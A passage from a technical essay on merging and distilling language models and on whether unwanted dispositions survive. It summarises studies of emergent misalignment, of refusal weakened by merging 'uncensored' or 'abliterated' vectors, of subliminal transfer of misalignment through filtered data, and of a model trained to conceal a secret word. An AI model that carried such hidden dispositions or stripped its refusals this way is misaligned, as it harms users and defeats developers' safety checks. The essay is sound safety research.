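| Task vector of B | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| **Uniform soup** | 1.35 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| **Task arithmetic**, λ = 1 | 1.7 | −1.6 | 0.9 |
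| **TIES**, top two changes kept, λ = 1 | 1.6 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| **DARE** with task arithmetic, p = 1/2, λ = 1/2 | 1.6 | −1.2 | 0.9 |

The task vectors add up to (+0.7, +0.4, +0.4). Task arithmetic adds this total to the base, and the soup adds half of it. Weight 1 changes by 0.6 in A but only 0.35 in the soup, because B hardly changed that weight.

TIES first trims A's +0.1 and B's +0.1, which leaves (+0.6, −0.4, 0) and (0, +0.8, +0.3). The remaining changes to weight 2 sum to +0.4, so TIES keeps the positive sign and discards A's −0.4. The merged changes are (+0.6, +0.8, +0.3).

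The DARE row shows the case where random dropping removes A's change to weight 2 and B's change to weight 1. DARE doubles the remaining changes to (+1.2, 0, +0.2) and (0, +1.6, +0.6), and half their sum is (+0.6, +0.8, +0.4). If it had removed A's change to weight 1 instead of weight 2, weight 1 would have stayed at 1.0 and A's main contribution would have been lost. This risk is serious with three weights but small with billions.

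The TIES result has A's first weight and B's second and third, much as a recombinant chromosome has some genes from each parent. Suppose that weight 1 gives A its coding ability and weight 2 gives it an unwanted preference. The merge then keeps the ability and removes the preference, but only because B happened to make a larger opposite change to weight 2. If the two traits were swapped, the merge would keep the preference and lose the ability, because TIES does not distinguish capabilities from dispositions.

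On real models, the evidence for TIES is mixed. When Yadav and colleagues tuned λ on held-out data, TIES beat task arithmetic in all five of their settings, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. The merged models still scored well below the separate ones, at 76.9% against 88.8% for the larger of two language models. With fixed settings and no held-out data, TIES did worse than task arithmetic on the smaller language model.

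Yu and colleagues tested both methods on three 13-billion-parameter models fine-tuned from Llama 2, one for following instructions, one for math and one for code. The table shows the win rate on following instructions (AlpacaEval), accuracy on school math problems (GSM8K) and the share of programming problems solved (MBPP).

| Model | Instructions | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction model | 67.2 | 2.2 | 34.0 |
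| Math model | – | 64.2 | – |
| Code model | – | – | 27.6 |
| Instruction + math, task arithmetic | 67.0 | 66.3 | 30.6 |
| The same with DARE | 67.5 | 66.3 | 32.4 |
| Instruction + math, TIES | 68.6 | 15.8 | 35.6 |
| The same with DARE | 68.7 | 36.2 | 37.0 |
| All three, task arithmetic | 69.0 | 58.5 | 29.8 |
| The same with DARE | 69.3 | 56.5 | 31.6 |

Taking the instruction model's score of 2.2 as the baseline, plain task arithmetic transferred all of the math ability in the two-model merge and about 91% of it in the three-model merge. TIES transferred about 22%, and adding DARE recovered only part of the loss. In the merge of the instruction and code models, TIES without DARE solved no programming problems. DARE made little difference to task arithmetic. The code model was also a poor source of coding ability, since the instruction model already wrote better code.

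Perhaps the paper's most informative result is that DARE could remove 90% of a single model's fine-tuning changes at random with little loss of performance, and 99% in a 70-billion-parameter math model. The changes that produce an ability must be spread widely and redundantly for it to survive this, so a developer has little hope of finding the weights behind one capability and copying only those. Dispositions may well be spread out in the same way, in which case removing changes at random would leave them in place too.

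### Shared adapters and chat vectors

An adapter is already a kind of task vector. The most common type, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W(new) = W + BA.

A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter that adds the product BA to W, where B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, needs about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Subtracting BA from the combined weights removes the adapter.

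Averaging two adapters' products BA gives a different result from averaging their factors B and A separately and then multiplying. If B and A were single numbers, with B₁A₁ = 2 × 3 = 6 and B₂A₂ = 4 × 1 = 4, the average change would be 5, but averaging the factors first would give 3 × 2 = 6. Averaging the factors creates cross terms such as B₁A₂, which neither developer trained. Some newer methods first align the adapters in a shared set of directions, and LoraHub uses a small amount of validation data to search for good mixing proportions.

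Developers can also move an adapter or task vector onto a different fine-tune of the same base. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, did this to give Chinese-language models the conversational training of an English one. They subtracted the weights of Llama 2 from those of Llama 2 Chat, which its developers had trained on instructions and human feedback. They then added the difference to a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 that had received further training on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese:

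θ(Chinese chat) = θ(Chinese) + (θ(English chat) − θ(base)).

GPT-4 graded the answers to 80 translated questions on a 10-point scale. The chat vector alone scored 7.03, conventional fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese examples scored 6.13, and the combination scored 7.37. On another developer's Chinese version of Llama, the chat vector alone scored 7.07, conventional fine-tuning 7.58, and the combination 7.86. Adding the vector to that model at half strength, without fine-tuning, lowered the score from 7.07 to 4.61.

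The chat vector also transferred dispositions. The resulting model declined inappropriate requests in Chinese, and the average toxicity of its continuations fell from 0.16 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for fine-tuning. The researchers wanted these dispositions to transfer, but adding a vector could presumably transfer unwanted ones just as easily.

### Do networks have anything like homologous chromosomes?

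Before chromosomes exchange segments, they pair with homologous partners, which have the same genes in the same order, so each chromosome gets back another version of whatever it gives up. Nothing in network design requires the five-thousandth weight to do the same job in two models. A skeptic may therefore object that networks have no equivalent of homology, and that comparing merging with recombination is only a metaphor.

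For two fine-tunes of one base, a shared history supplies the correspondence, because each weight started at the same value with the same role. Researchers test whether two such models are compatible by following the straight line between them, θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, as α goes from 0 to 1. The barrier is

barrier = (highest loss on the line) − (larger of the two models' own losses).

If both models have a loss of 2.0 and the worst mixture has a loss of 2.1, the barrier is 0.1. A barrier near zero is called linear mode connectivity and means both models lie in one connected region of low loss. Averaging them is then safe, at least for the ability the loss measures.

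Two networks that start from the same weights cannot always be merged successfully. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) reports experiments on pairs of image networks that started from identical random weights and were trained on the same examples in different orders. On harder datasets such as ImageNet, mixing their weights produced a network that did no better than guessing. When the pair shared the first part of training before separating, mixing their weights did not reduce accuracy. Fine-tunes of one base model merge easily because they share nearly all of their training.

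Networks trained separately lack this correspondence because their units may be in different orders. Reordering a layer's units with a permutation P turns the incoming weights W₁ into PW₁ and the outgoing weights W₂ into W₂Pᵀ. The two changes cancel, so the network computes what it did before. A developer can therefore reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging. Finding the best match is a standard assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost.

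It is still unclear how much correspondence this recovers. Entezari and colleagues proposed in 2022 that all networks with the same architecture and training data are linearly connected once reordered. Song and Zheng cite a proof for sufficiently wide two-layer networks, which are far simpler than a language model. They also describe two remaining obstacles. Matched networks can still differ in the typical size of their internal signals, although rescaling helps. If two networks rely on different features of the data, no simple path connects them. Models with different architectures don't have the same list of weights to match.

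*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) examines when attention layers with different weights compute the same function. These layers are the parts of a language model that relate tokens to one another. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) connects linear mode connectivity with whether individual neurons are identifiable.

Correspondence can also fade as a model receives more training. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually changes a weight by less than 0.002, whereas continued pretraining can soon produce changes of around 0.03. Code Llama is Llama 2 after another 500 billion tokens of training, mostly on code. They took a programming model fine-tuned from Code Llama and computed its task vector against Llama 2 rather than Code Llama. Dropping only 10% of that vector cut the share of programming problems the model solved from 63.4% to zero. Adding a chat vector did work on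 Chinese models that had also moved away from Llama 2, but the one that Huang and colleagues trained themselves had received less than a hundredth as much extra text as Code Llama. Two lineages that keep training separately may therefore gradually become impossible to merge, much as diverging populations become separate species.

The objection therefore mostly fails for fine-tunes of the same base, though it mostly holds for models with different bases. A better objection is that recombination reshuffles discrete genes, and matching weight positions do not guarantee that networks have anything like genes. The DARE result suggests that fine-tuned abilities are spread across a very large number of weights. Merging has the alignment that recombination needs, but it may lack the separable units that make recombination so good at breaking associations.

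### Searching for good merges

Developers still have to choose the models, the scaling factors and sometimes a different proportion for each layer. In 2025, Akiba, Shing and colleagues at Sakana AI published work that used an evolutionary algorithm to make these choices. The algorithm creates many merge recipes, tests the resulting models, and derives new recipes from the most successful ones. It can adjust the proportions layer by layer and choose a path through the layers of both parent models. The researchers merged a Japanese language model with English-language math models and obtained a model that could solve math problems in Japanese.

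M2N2, which Abrantes, Lange and Tang introduced in 2025, is closer to biological recombination than most merging methods. Most methods fix in advance which blocks of weights they treat as units, but M2N2 evolves a split point in the list of weights. The offspring leans toward one parent before that point and toward the other after it. When pairing parents, M2N2 favors a second parent that does well on the examples where the first does badly. To keep the population varied, models compete for limited credit on each example, so a model that solves rare problems can survive even if its average score is mediocre.

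In the first section's terms, selection determines where the genome breaks in M2N2. This could separate a capability from a disposition if the two depend on different stretches of weights. But a search that rewards only capability doesn't favor such a break, and a disposition that doesn't affect the score can hitchhike in the winning recipe. To select against that disposition, the developers would have to be able to measure it and include it in the score.

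Testing many merges takes a lot of compute, so it helps to predict which pairs are worth trying. Hu and colleagues proposed a measure for this in 2024 called model kinship, which is the similarity between two models' task vectors. They found that merging very similar models tends to bring smaller gains. When developers repeatedly merge only the top scorers, the models grow more alike and stop improving. Occasionally including a less similar model helps. Averaging in the soup experiments also helped more when the models had changed in different directions. The best model to merge with is probably one that shares the same base but has learned something different.

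### Merging whatever is available

Much of the research so far merged models that specialize in clearly separate tasks, but public collections are messier. For *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) collected 12 public fine-tunes of each of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They merged random subsets of 2 to 12 models, with 15 subsets for every size below 12, and tested the results on 16 standard benchmarks.

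Besides task arithmetic and TIES, they tested Model Stock, which mixes the average of the fine-tuned models with the base model, and three methods that modify the main directions of the task vectors: TSV-Merge, Iso-C and Subspace Boosting. The table shows the average change in accuracy relative to the base model, with the share of merges that beat the base model in brackets.

| Method | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models |
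|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 (49%) | +0.74 (100%) | +1.02 (100%) |
| Task arithmetic + Subspace Boosting | −4.52 (23%) | −0.37 (63%) | +1.07 (100%) |
| TIES | +0.11 (78%) | +0.18 (87%) | +0.13 (75%) |
| Model Stock | +0.02 (53%) | +0.09 (82%) | +0.13 (100%) |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 (22%) | −2.04 (8%) | −2.36 (0%) |
| Iso-C | −0.47 (33%) | −1.97 (12%) | −5.36 (0%) |

Only task arithmetic, the oldest of these methods, reliably gave more than negligible gains, and even those were about 1%. Once the merge included enough models, it also beat the best single fine-tune for three of the four bases, even though only 12 of the 48 fine-tunes were better than their own base.

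The methods that did worst, TSV-Merge and Iso-C, also moved the weights furthest from the base, which probably took them out of the connected low-loss region. Model Stock has the opposite problem. It sets the share of the average in the mix to

t = N cos φ / (1 + (N − 1) cos φ),

where N is the number of models and φ is the typical angle between their task vectors. At right angles cos φ is zero, so t is zero too and the method returns the base unchanged. Unrelated fine-tunes tend to be nearly perpendicular, which leaves Model Stock little to do.

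The comparison is somewhat unfair to TIES. After preliminary tests, Hitit and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for TIES and 1.0 for task arithmetic, so TIES could hardly have moved far from the base. The study also tests whether merging improves a model in general, not whether it can transfer one particular skill. When the researchers merged only math and medical models, the result did nearly as well in each field as a merge of that field's models alone. Merging still looks like a reasonable way to transfer a well-defined capability from a known donor, but merging a random set of public models is much less promising.

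By 2026 merging was an ordinary part of language-model development, according to Song and Zheng, and researchers were paying more attention to its failures. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) investigates merges whose performance collapses, using 64 models made by fine-tuning each of eight base models separately on eight language tasks, and 25 random groups of eight existing fine-tuned models.

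All of these studies judge merged models mainly by their capabilities. Hitit and colleagues collected 12 public fine-tunes of each base model. Each set included at least one "abliterated" model, which its maker had altered to stop refusing requests, so every 12-model merge included one too. The set for the smallest Llama model also included a model fine-tuned for safety. None of the 16 benchmarks tested whether the merged models still refused requests.

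## Which dispositions survive a merge

A merge can change a model's dispositions as well as its capabilities, but capability benchmarks measure only the latter. Simple arithmetic partly determines whether the recipient can take a donor's capability without its disposition.

### Averaging and blending inheritance

Suppose a donor has a capability and a disposition that the recipient lacks, and both scores vary linearly with the weights. For a change v to the base model's weights θ₀,

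capability(θ₀ + v) = C₀ + c·v

disposition(θ₀ + v) = D₀ + d·v

C₀ and D₀ are the base model's scores, and c and d list how strongly each weight affects each score. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Let τ be the donor's task vector, and suppose the recipient's own task vector affects neither score. If the recipient makes up a share λ of the merge, then

capability(merge) = C₀ + (1 − λ) c·τ

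disposition(merge) = D₀ + (1 − λ) d·τ

The merged model therefore retains a fraction 1 − λ of both the donor's added capability and its added disposition. An equal mix keeps half of each, and merging the result in equal parts with another clean model leaves a quarter of each. The developer can adjust λ to keep more or less of both, but cannot change the ratio between them.

Suppose a breeder crosses two haploid organisms, one with both the capability and the disposition and one with neither, and the genes for the two traits are on different chromosomes. A quarter of the offspring will have both traits, a quarter neither, a quarter only the capability and a quarter only the disposition. The offspring have half of each trait on average, but the breeder can keep just those with the capability alone. Merging doesn't allow this selection, because every equal average of the same two models is identical.

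Many nineteenth-century naturalists believed that heredity worked by blending, with each child an average of its parents. Random mating would then halve the variance of a trait every generation, because the average of two independent values with variance V has variance V/2. Selection would soon have little variation left to act on. Genes avoid this problem because they are inherited whole, but merging models by averaging their weights does not avoid it.

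A merge can still separate the traits if the developer has a vector that isolates the capability, so that c·v is positive and d·v is zero, or if behavior responds nonlinearly to the weights. Suppose half of the donor's vector is enough for 80% of the capability, but the disposition appears only above 70% of the vector. An equal mix then has most of the capability and none of the disposition. If the two responses were swapped, the mix would keep most of the disposition and lose the capability. Halving the donor's vector without merging in a partner is a useful control, because it would give the same result.

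Two scores can respond differently to a merge even if both are linear. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging the instruction-trained versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their respective base models. Safety scores on a toxicity test fell toward the base models' level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. The linear account predicts this if both parents know much the same facts, as a base model and its instruction-trained version probably do.

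### Shared dispositions persist and unshared ones fade

Zhou and Rodolà measured how merging affects a real disposition, emergent misalignment, which is the broad harmful behavior that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data. For each of two base models, they took one published adapter trained on bad medical advice and one trained on risky financial advice. Both kinds of adapter also make the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

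The medical and financial adapters were merged with each other, and separately, a misaligned adapter was merged with a benign one of matched size. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained after each merge.

| Partner's share of the merge | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, partner also misaligned | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
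| Llama-3.1-8B, partner also misaligned | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Linear prediction, benign partner | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

Merging two lineages that share an unwanted disposition cannot be expected to remove it, even if they acquired it from different training data. When a misaligned model was merged with a benign one, the misalignment disappeared much faster than the linear account predicts. Some of this nonlinearity may come from the measure, which counts an answer as misaligned only if a judge's score falls below a cutoff.

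A shared disposition does not seem to add up when adapters are merged, either. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, added together four adapters trained on different kinds of bad data. The combination raised the log-probability of misaligned answers less than three of the four adapters did alone. But training on harmless data raised it nearly as much, so this is weak evidence about misalignment itself.

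Zhou and Rodolà also found that the narrow behavior each adapter's training targeted usually survived merging better than the broad misalignment did. When a benign adapter made up 40% of the merge on Qwen, the medical adapter kept 37% of its narrow behavior but only 10% of its broad misalignment. A smaller comparison on the same base gave 28% and 5%. Across four adapters and seven mixing weights, the narrow behavior survived significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly worse in none. In the range of mixes they defined in advance as useful, it survived better in 11 of 16.

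The gap also appeared with math and retrieval adapters on Llama, which brought the total to 44 of 56 comparisons, again with no reversals. However, the gap could be very small. When random changes made up a quarter of the merge, the financial adapter on Qwen kept 88% of its narrow behavior and 87% of its broad misalignment. At its natural size, the retrieval adapter removed both behaviors even at a 10% share, so a strongly aligned partner may leave nothing to compare.

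In these experiments, the "trained capability" was giving harmful advice, so the results show that a harmful behavior learned directly can outlast a broader one that arose as a side effect. They do not show that a useful skill would outlast an unwanted disposition, and a disposition that developers trained deliberately might last just as long as a skill. A developer who dilutes a suspicious adapter and then tests only for broad misalignment may find none even though the model still gives dangerous medical advice.

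The difference seems to come from how redundantly the adapter stores each behavior. Zhou and Rodolà tested each adapter unmerged, keeping random subsets of its changes, and the narrow behavior survived better than the broad misalignment in all 30 trials. On Qwen, keeping the largest quarter of the changes preserved 86% of the narrow behavior and 74% of the broad misalignment, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither. The earlier DARE results are consistent with this because DARE enlarges the changes it keeps. This test apparently did not, so a random quarter acted roughly like the whole adapter at quarter strength. When Zhou and Rodolà merged with DARE, both behaviors survived about as well as under plain averaging, or better.

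The merge formula made little difference to the separation between the narrow behavior and the broad misalignment. TIES weakened both more than plain averaging did at the same mixing weight, so it is fairer to compare mixes that left equal amounts of the narrow behavior. On Qwen, averaging at 0.3 and TIES at 0.2 both left 50% of the narrow behavior, while averaging left 34% of the broad misalignment and TIES left 26%. On Llama, DARE at 0.3 and TIES at 0.2 both left 36% of the narrow behavior, while DARE left 17% of the broad misalignment and TIES left 14%.

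Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, so the pattern may not hold for models whose weights have all changed. They also wrote the test questions for the financial adapters, and consider the medical results better evidence. Emergent misalignment may also be an unusually fragile disposition. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on minor properties of the training data. A few aligned examples seemed to erase it almost immediately, largely because the responses in the two datasets differed in length.

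### Abilities that no merge recreates

Some abilities arise only when a model learns two tasks together. Zhou and Rodolà studied this with activation oracles, adapters that let a model answer questions about another model's internal activations. One oracle was trained to classify activations, one to answer questions about another model's instructions, and one to do both. They tested whether the oracles could name a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, a task none of them had been trained on.

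On Qwen3-8B, the jointly trained oracle named the secret word in 23.7% of cases, while neither single-task oracle exceeded 9.5%. Merges of the two single-task oracles scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge had 84% of the joint oracle's classification ability but only 53% of its ability to name the word.

To see why, Zhou and Rodolà split the joint oracle's weight changes into

τ(joint) = α τ(classification) + β τ(questions) + remainder,

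choosing α and β to make the remainder as small as possible. The two parents' vectors accounted for only 37% of the squared length of the joint vector on Qwen3-8B, and 30% on a second model, Gemma-2-9B. The remainder was useless alone, naming no secret words at all. Adding it gradually to the best combination of the parents raised accuracy almost in a straight line, from 9.7% to 23.7%.

The parents' vectors were nearly perpendicular, so interference was not the main obstacle. The remainder points in directions that the parents' vectors do not contain, so no choice of mixing weights can produce it. A developer who wants such an ability needs access to a jointly trained donor or must do the joint training.

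### The missing test of a useful skill and an unwanted disposition

A direct test of whether merging can separate a useful skill from an unwanted disposition would merge a donor that has both into a recipient that has neither, then measure how much of each survives. No published test of this kind has turned up. The closest is an experiment on small, older models.

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, fine-tuned copies of BERT to judge whether movie reviews were positive. They inserted special tokens into some training reviews so that each copy learned a shortcut, such as judging a review by which of two tokens came last. Averaging six copies with different shortcuts reduced accuracy on tests of the shortcuts to about chance, while accuracy on ordinary reviews rose slightly. When two models shared a shortcut, averaging preserved it with only a small loss.

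The loss of the shortcuts in the average of six models is unsurprising, because linear averaging would leave each shortcut at a sixth of its original strength. But averages of two models also lost both shortcuts when the models were weighted about equally, which suggests a nonlinear response.

Zaman and colleagues found similar results with social bias. One tweet classifier was biased by the author's age and another by the author's gender. Merging them reduced the age gap in predictions from 0.185 to 0.063 and the gender gap from 0.122 to 0.047, and lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. These reductions are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the bias scores to choose the mixing proportions. In a third test, three GPT-2 models memorized partly overlapping sets of news articles. Relative to GPT-2 before fine-tuning, the model made by averaging them retained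 about 97% of the memorization of shared articles and 44% of the memorization of articles that only one model had seen.

In all these experiments, both the donor and the recipient already had the useful skill, so the merge removed unwanted traits without transferring any capability. A developer could still use this finding if several donors share the desired skill but have different unwanted dispositions. Averaging the donors first should preserve the skill and weaken each disposition, and the developer could then merge the averaged model into the recipient. However, merging requires a shared base model, so any unwanted disposition in the base is likely to be present in every donor, and averaging cannot be expected to remove it.

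### Refusal in merged models

Researchers have studied refusal of harmful requests more than any other disposition in merged models. The main finding of Hammoud and colleagues' 2024 paper, subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", is that one misaligned model can dominate the safety behavior of a merge while ordinary measures of performance barely change, according to *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025).

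More recent results suggest that the damage depends on the merge strength and the base model. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merged models from three bases, using four merge methods and five strengths. They added either a math skill or a task vector from an "uncensored" model, which complies with requests the base would refuse. The table shows how often the models complied with 400 harmful requests.

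| Base model | Before merging | With the math skill | With the uncensored vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | As low as 9% | Up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | As low as 7% | Up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51–65% | 51–65% |

The apparent improvement from the math skill was mostly a scoring error involving copyrighted text, but the skill clearly did not weaken refusal in Qwen or Llama. In Mistral, which refused less to begin with, the math skill weakened refusal almost as much as the uncensored vector did. The four merge methods differed by at most 3.5 points.

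Refusal in Qwen changed almost linearly with the strength of the uncensored vector. At full strength, the vector raised compliance by 41 points, so a linear response would give about 28% compliance at strength 0.2 and 45% at 0.6. The actual figures were 26% and 46%. Llama's response was less linear, with 31% compliance at strength 0.6 instead of the predicted 39%. Emergent misalignment fades quickly when diluted, but these results give little reason to expect every disposition to do so.

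A low compliance rate on a fixed list of requests is also limited evidence of safety. Ma and colleagues found that it did not predict how well a merged model resisted deliberate attacks. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that models that pass safety checks separately can fail them once merged, so developers have to test the merged model itself.

Merging can also preserve refusal while destroying a more precise safety skill. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of the small model Gemma-3-1B to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on four levels and another to refuse harmful requests, then merged the two in equal proportions.

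| Model | Correct harm grades | Refused adversarial requests | Answered harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The plain average kept about 88% of the refusal model's gain over the base but only 16% of the grading model's. Guessing among four levels would give the correct grade about 25% of the time, so the merged models probably often gave no grade at all, which doesn't necessarily mean they failed to recognize harm.

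The two task vectors were nearly perpendicular, so they did not directly oppose each other. But the refusal vector was four to five times as large in each layer, probably because the refusal model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000. TIES keeps the largest changes, so it favors the larger vector.

Choudhary and colleagues repeated the experiment with 9,000 examples for each model. Averaging then produced refusal in 58.8% of cases, but correct grades fell slightly to 10.5%, so the amount of training data does not fully explain the loss. Combining DARE and TIES now favored grading, with 20.0% correct grades and 29.2% refusal, about the base model's level. These results come from one small model and one pair of skills, but they suggest that a donor's heavily trained disposition could overwhelm a lightly trained capability, and that the choice of merge method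 could reverse the outcome.

### Protecting the recipient's refusal

Hammoud and colleagues proposed adding synthetic safety data and treating safety as one more skill to optimize during the merge. SafeMERGE, a later method, compares each layer's changes with those of a safety-aligned model and reverts the layers that differ too much.

Roy and colleagues' own method, AlignMerge, instead penalizes changes in directions that strongly affect safety. In their example, the penalty is nine times as large for a change in a sensitive direction as for an equal change in an insensitive one, so the merge makes most of its changes where they affect safety least. They report better safety with little or no loss of ability across five model families. The method's objective includes one of their main safety measures, so improvement on that measure is weaker evidence than the reported reduction in toxicity.

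Ma and colleagues tried to remove the harmful part of a donor's vector before merging:

τ(cleaned) = τ − Pτ

Here P picks out the part of τ that lies in a small set of directions associated with refusal. The directions come from comparing each base with an "abliterated" version, which had been altered to remove its tendency to refuse. About 0.1% of the math vector's squared length lay in these directions, compared with 99% of the uncensored vector's. The 99% figure is high partly because the uncensored vector came from the same kind of alteration that defined the directions.

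| Base model | Compliance, plain merge | Compliance, cleaned merge | Math score, plain and cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 18% | 80%, 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 18% | 69%, 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 48% | 49%, 49% |

Cleaning restored refusal to about the level of each base, and the math scores barely changed. But Qwen already scored 80% before the merge, so its math ability did not come from a donor. No donor in these experiments had both a useful skill and an unwanted disposition.

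The method also failed on a donor whose maker had removed its refusals by further training instead of abliteration. Only 0.1% of that donor's vector lay in the refusal directions, yet merging it raised Qwen's compliance to 47%, and cleaning reduced this only to 45%. An ordinary instruction fine-tune raised compliance from 20% to 28%, and cleaning did not help there either. A vector can therefore weaken refusal even when it overlaps little with the known refusal directions. The method comes closest to producing the isolated capability vector that the linear account requires, but only for a disposition whose directions the developer has already found.

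### Subtracting an unwanted disposition

A developer can also train a model to have only the unwanted disposition, then subtract its task vector σ from the merged model. On the linear account, this lowers the disposition by d·σ and changes the capability by −c·σ. Subtracting the original donor's vector would remove the capability along with the disposition, so the developer needs a σ that affects other abilities as little as possible.

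The subtraction experiments by Ilharco and colleagues suggest the side effects can be small. Their largest image model lost about one point on the control task for every 18 points it lost on the targeted tasks. But the researchers could collect training examples of what they subtracted, whereas a developer may not know how to produce examples of a broader disposition.

Subtraction has been less successful against emergent misalignment. Nadaf identified directions in a model's internal activations that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. He translated these into directions in the weights and subtracted the corresponding part from three misaligned adapters. Broad misalignment did not weaken more than the narrow behavior in any of them, and where the two differed measurably, the narrow behavior weakened more. The subtracted part made up only 0.3% of the adapter's total change,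 about as much as a random piece of the same size would remove. Nadaf tested only one way of translating the activation directions into weights, so another might work better.

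## Distillation between models that share a base

Merging adds everything in the donor's task vector at once. Distillation gives the developer more control, because they choose the text the recipient learns from. To transfer a donor's math ability without its preference for certain products, they could collect only its math solutions and delete any that mention those products. Between models with the same base, this filtering often fails because of subliminal learning, in which the recipient picks up the donor's dispositions from text that doesn't express them.

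### Three ways to distill

In distillation, the donor is the teacher and the recipient is the student. At each position in a text, let p(v) be the probability the teacher gives to token v, and q(v) the probability the student gives it. A standard measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

which sums over all tokens and is zero only when the two distributions agree.

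| Method | Who writes the text | Loss at each position | What the developer needs from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | Teacher | −log q(x), where x is the token the teacher wrote | Text |
| Token probabilities | Usually the teacher | KL(p‖q) | Probabilities for all tokens, or at least the likeliest ones |
| On-policy | Student | log q(x) − log p(x), where x is the token the student wrote | The probability of each token in a text the teacher did not write |

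Suppose there are only three possible tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the student gives them 80%, 10% and 10%. With sampled text, the loss is 0.22 when the teacher writes the first token and 2.30 when it writes either of the others, or 1.26 on average. Of this, 0.94 comes from the teacher's own randomness, which training can't remove, and the other 0.32 is KL(p‖q). Sampled text and token probabilities therefore push the student in the same direction on average, but sampled text provides only one random draw at each position instead of the whole distribution, so a faint trait may need far more text to transfer.

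In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher only scores it. If the student generates the first token, its loss is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, and training makes that token less likely. If it generates the second, its loss is log(0.1/0.4) = −1.39, and training makes that token more likely. Averaged over the student's own text, the loss is KL(q‖p), the reverse of KL(p‖q). *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) explains that KL(q‖p) discourages the student from generating text to which the teacher assigns low probability, while KL(p‖q) pushes it to cover everything the teacher might generate.

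Some versions compare the two models on every possible token, and others only on the tokens to which the student gives the highest probability, which *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as an approximation that needs less computation. The most common choice, according to *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026), is to score only the token the student wrote. On-policy distillation might seem the safest method, since the student never trains on text the teacher wrote.

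### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, tested whether filtering a teacher's text keeps its trait out of the student. The teachers wrote number lists, as in the usual owl experiment, but also code and step-by-step reasoning about math problems. Some teachers got their trait from an instruction and others from fine-tuning. The researchers deleted everything that referred to the trait and any number lists that didn't match a strict format, then fine-tuned the original model on the remaining data to make the student. They compared the student with the original model and with a control student trained on numbers that the original model had written without the instruction.

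The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that in the paper's experiments with GPT-4.1, students trained on numbers named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher without a favorite. Students trained on code also picked up the teacher's preferences.

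Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Students of misaligned teachers gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, one student replied that "the best solution is to murder him in his sleep," which became the title of a Live Science article. In the test closest to real practice, a teacher fine-tuned on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on math problems. The researchers trained a student only on reasoning that reached the correct answer and looked aligned. It still became misaligned, while the students of aligned teachers did not.

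Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objected in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* that the filter missed something. Cloud and colleagues looked for leftover references by reading many examples, asking language models to classify the data, and trying in-context learning, which means placing the examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones went with a trait.

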